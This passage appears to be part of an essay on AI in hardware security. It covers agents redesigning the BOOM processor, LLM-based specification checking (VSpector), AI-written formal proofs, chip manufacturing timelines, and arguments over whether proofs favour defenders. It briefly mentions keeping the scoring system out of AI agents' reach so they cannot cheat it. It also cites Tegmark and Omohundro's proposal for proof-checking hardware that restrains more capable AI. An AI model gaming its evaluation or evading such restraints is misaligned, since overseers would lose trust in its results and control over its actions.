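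In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) gave agents the harder job of improving BOOM, an open-source processor that reorders instructions and that people had already been improving for more than ten years. The agents, built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, studied records of where the processor lost time, proposed changes and wrote them into the design. A separate system, which the agents could not alter, then checked that the new version worked and measured its speed. Setting up the process took many months, and the final run took less than a month.

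The resulting design completed 85% more instructions per clock cycle than the original, and its clock could run 27% faster. Together these made it 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of benchmarks, though it took up 33% more chip area. The 27% figure comes from a model of an old manufacturing process whose details are public. When the team tried the design on a modern commercial process, its slowest circuit path was about 14% longer than the original's, so its clock would have to run slower than the original's. That would reduce the overall speedup to about 1.6 times. The agents could not correct this because the team wasn't allowed to show them the commercial process's confidential data.

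The BLOOM result is good evidence that agents can do skilled design work, but weak evidence about security. The system rewarded speed and correct results, so the agents added data prefetchers and adjusted the branch predictor, which are the kinds of component that time protection has to reset. The scoring did nothing to discourage new leaks. A different score could reward designs that leak less, but someone would first have to write an automatic leak test that the agents couldn't cheat.

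### Finding flaws before manufacture

Engineers can fix a flaw found before manufacture by editing the design, so AI could help hardware most at this stage. The clearest result comes from VSpector, which compares a processor's design with the written specification. A language model splits the specification into separate rules, finds the code that implements each one and checks whether the code breaks the rule. Two further checks look for exceptions elsewhere in the specification and for mistakes in the model's interpretation of the code.

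Jia and colleagues tested it on two open-source processors. One of them was CVA6, on which Wistoff and colleagues had tried out time protection.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Rules checked | 5,685 |
| Suspected violations | 1,083 |
| Left after the two further checks | 217 |
| Confirmed by people | 148 |
| Distinct bugs | 73 |
| Bugs nobody had reported before | 42 |

The whole exercise cost $909. By publication, the processors' developers had fixed 19 of the new bugs and confirmed another 11. In one bug, a command meant to clear a virtual machine's old address translations could leave them in place.

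For comparison, the team ran a leading processor fuzzer for 24 hours on each design. It tried more than 360,000 test programs and found two of the 73 bugs, neither new. It also found four bugs VSpector had missed, though others had already reported them. A longer run might have found more. Fuzzing compares the processor with a simulator, so it can't reveal a bug in a feature the simulator leaves out.

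People still had to throw out almost a third of the final reports, mostly because the model had misread the specification or the code. Even with a better model, VSpector would miss timing flaws, because it checks for violations of the specification, which has no rules about timing. A processor with no protection against Spectre can therefore pass every check.

Other work also relies on conventional tools to catch the models' errors. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes contests in which teams search for flaws that the organizers have planted in OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip. The teams' language models suggested likely bugs and tests, but a simulation or a formal check had to confirm each bug. In *Automated Multi-Line Bug Repair Using Model Checker Aided LLMs* (2026), a model failed to repair a planted bug on its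 own but succeeded once it was given a formal statement of a requirement that the faulty design violated, though this is a single example.

Commercial chips are harder targets. Arteris, writing before VSpector appeared, noted that AI had not yet found any notable flaw in silicon and suggested that a lack of training material was one reason. It counted 395 million public code repositories on GitHub but fewer than 900 designs in OpenCores, an archive of open hardware. A chipmaker could get around this by giving a model its own confidential designs, which outside researchers don't have. Chipmakers, who already decide what to disclose, are therefore also best placed to use these tools.

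Large processors increasingly consist of several smaller chips, called chiplets, in one package. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) reports that current AI tools do not account for the connections between chiplets or for which parts should trust which. The Fabricked attack exploited this kind of connection in AMD's server processors. Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri (2026) warn in *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* that language models also introduce severe vulnerabilities into the designs they help to write.

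### Proofs written by AI

Testing can find bugs, but only a proof can rule out a whole class of them. Proofs about real software used to take experts years. An AI can now write the proof, and people can rely on it without trusting the AI, because a program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows.

AI systems quickly got better at proving theorems about software in 2026. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reported that two reasoning models both failed to prove a theorem from seL4 that human experts prove in three steps. In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had proved all 4,257 theorems the researchers selected from Iris, a system for reasoning about programs that share memory, and another 217 about Rust's standard libraries.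 The researchers gave the model whole theorems, let it choose its approach, and sent it the proof checker's error messages for up to 30 attempts. Earlier systems had proved roughly 12 to 48% of the theorems in other, mostly easier collections.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second model had many attempts and useful feedback. Human experts had already published proofs of most of the Iris theorems, so Claude may have seen some of them in training. People had also chosen the statements to be proved, which is a large part of the work.

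In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, MIT researchers Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel used for teaching. They proved their theorem about the compiled machine code running on a detailed formal model of a RISC-V processor, so they didn't have to assume that the compiler was correct. The work took 102 days, including the time to build the framework.

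The proof is about 1.6 million lines long for a kernel of 6,657 lines, or some 240 lines of proof per line of code, which few people would write by hand. The researchers still planned the layers of the proof themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They found 11 bugs in the kernel, some of which could crash it.

The theorem guarantees that programs can't corrupt the kernel, but it doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another. xv6 is also tiny. A standard build of Linux has about a thousand times as much code, by Binarly's count, and its developers change it constantly.

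Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, used this approach to go from application software to a small RISC-V processor in five weeks, with five AI agents and ordinary consumer subscriptions. He submitted the processor for manufacture through a service that puts many people's designs on one chip. In the version that Hickey measured, only 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells (31.9%) came from sources that the proof checker had checked. Agents had written the rest as ordinary hardware code. Automatic comparisons checked that later versions of the design matched earlier ones, but they would not catch errors already present in the earlier versions.

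Hickey is a specialist in formal proof, he describes the design as modest, and his paper ends before anyone could test the finished chip. Still, his work suggests that one expert can now attempt something that used to take a team.

### What AI cannot hurry

A factory builds a chip layer by layer, which usually takes months for the most advanced chips. Better design software doesn't make the machines run faster. Engineers then test the finished chips, and if they find a serious fault, the factory has to start again.

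Even before manufacture, computer simulations of the design take much of the time. In the Berkeley experiment, each round of changes took 41 hours when the agents were optimizing overall speed, and simulation and other measurements took up most of that. The simulations also slowed down as the design grew.

Suppose a three-year cycle consists of two years of design and one year of manufacture and testing, and AI makes the design work ten times faster. The cycle shrinks from 36 months to 2.4 + 12 = 14.4 months. If owners replace a tenth of their machines each year, as in the earlier example, half the machines get the new chip after 6.2 years instead of eight, because replacing that many still takes five years. A patch that AI writes for existing machines can help far sooner.

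Arm designed Morello, a prototype CHERI chip, in about a year, but CHERI took about 16 years to reach its first product, mostly because it lacked customers. AI might help by recompiling and repairing old programs cheaply, which would remove one of the buyers' objections, but they could still choose not to buy the chip.

### Whether the defender wins in the end

The AI-safety researcher David Dalrymple (Davidad) thinks that progress in AI should eventually favour defenders. In *flexHEG*, a talk on protecting AI chips, he says that when attack and defence both become as capable as they can be, "the defender just wins". He points to HACMS, a DARPA project from the 2010s that he says showed people can build software with no exploitable bugs. A program is a finite object, and a proof can cover every input it might receive. If the proof is right, even a better attacker has no bug to find.

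On this view, the obstacle is labour, not mathematics. Dalrymple gives the example of adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them, and he expects AI to make such work much cheaper. The xv6 proof supports his claim about cost. He makes an exception for supply-chain, electromagnetic and physical-access attacks, and says it is "less clearly possible" to secure hardware against the last two.

Spectre and Rowhammer exploit hardware flaws, but an attacker launches them with ordinary software and never touches the machine. A proof about software doesn't rule them out. Such a proof protects the defender only if the hardware behaves as the proof assumes, and nobody has shown that for a fast commercial processor.

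In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending proofs to hardware. In their "provably compliant hardware", a device such as a GPU or a robot checks for a valid proof or cryptographic signature before it acts, and refuses if the action would break its formal rules. A small, simple checker could restrain an AI far more capable than itself, because proofs are easy to check even when they are hard to find, and no AI could prove a false statement, however intelligent it became.

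An attacker can get around a correct proof by finding a place where the real chip differs from the one in the proof. Such differences exist even in careful work. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official formal model of RISC-V, which many other proofs could have relied on. The Berkeley agents raised their processor's clock speed on one model of a factory and lowered it on another. The physics of Rowhammer is still not fully understood. Hickey leaves semiconductor physics out of his proof and lists it as something the reader has to trust.

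A tamper-proof enclosure has the same difficulty. Dalrymple argues that it should be possible to list every way of getting information out of a sealed box, because anything that leaves has to cross its surface and signals weaken with distance. Sensors and artificial noise could then block each route. This is a sensible reason to try, but the argument rests on physics and can't be checked like a mathematical proof. He acknowledges that some engineering problems remain unsolved.

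Defenders would still be much better off with proofs than without them. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in a small kernel and one in the processor model. Once someone corrects the model, every later proof that uses it improves. An attacker who has to find an unknown effect in the silicon has a far harder job than one who can look for a buffer overflow.

Several of the hardware remedies in the table would also make the hardware models that proofs rely on more accurate. If memory has a counter for every row, a proof can reasonably assume that the memory keeps its contents. The unfinished seL4 proofs about timing also depend on a hardware fix, processors with a proper reset. AI may therefore soon be able to write proofs that hold only on machines most people won't own for another decade.
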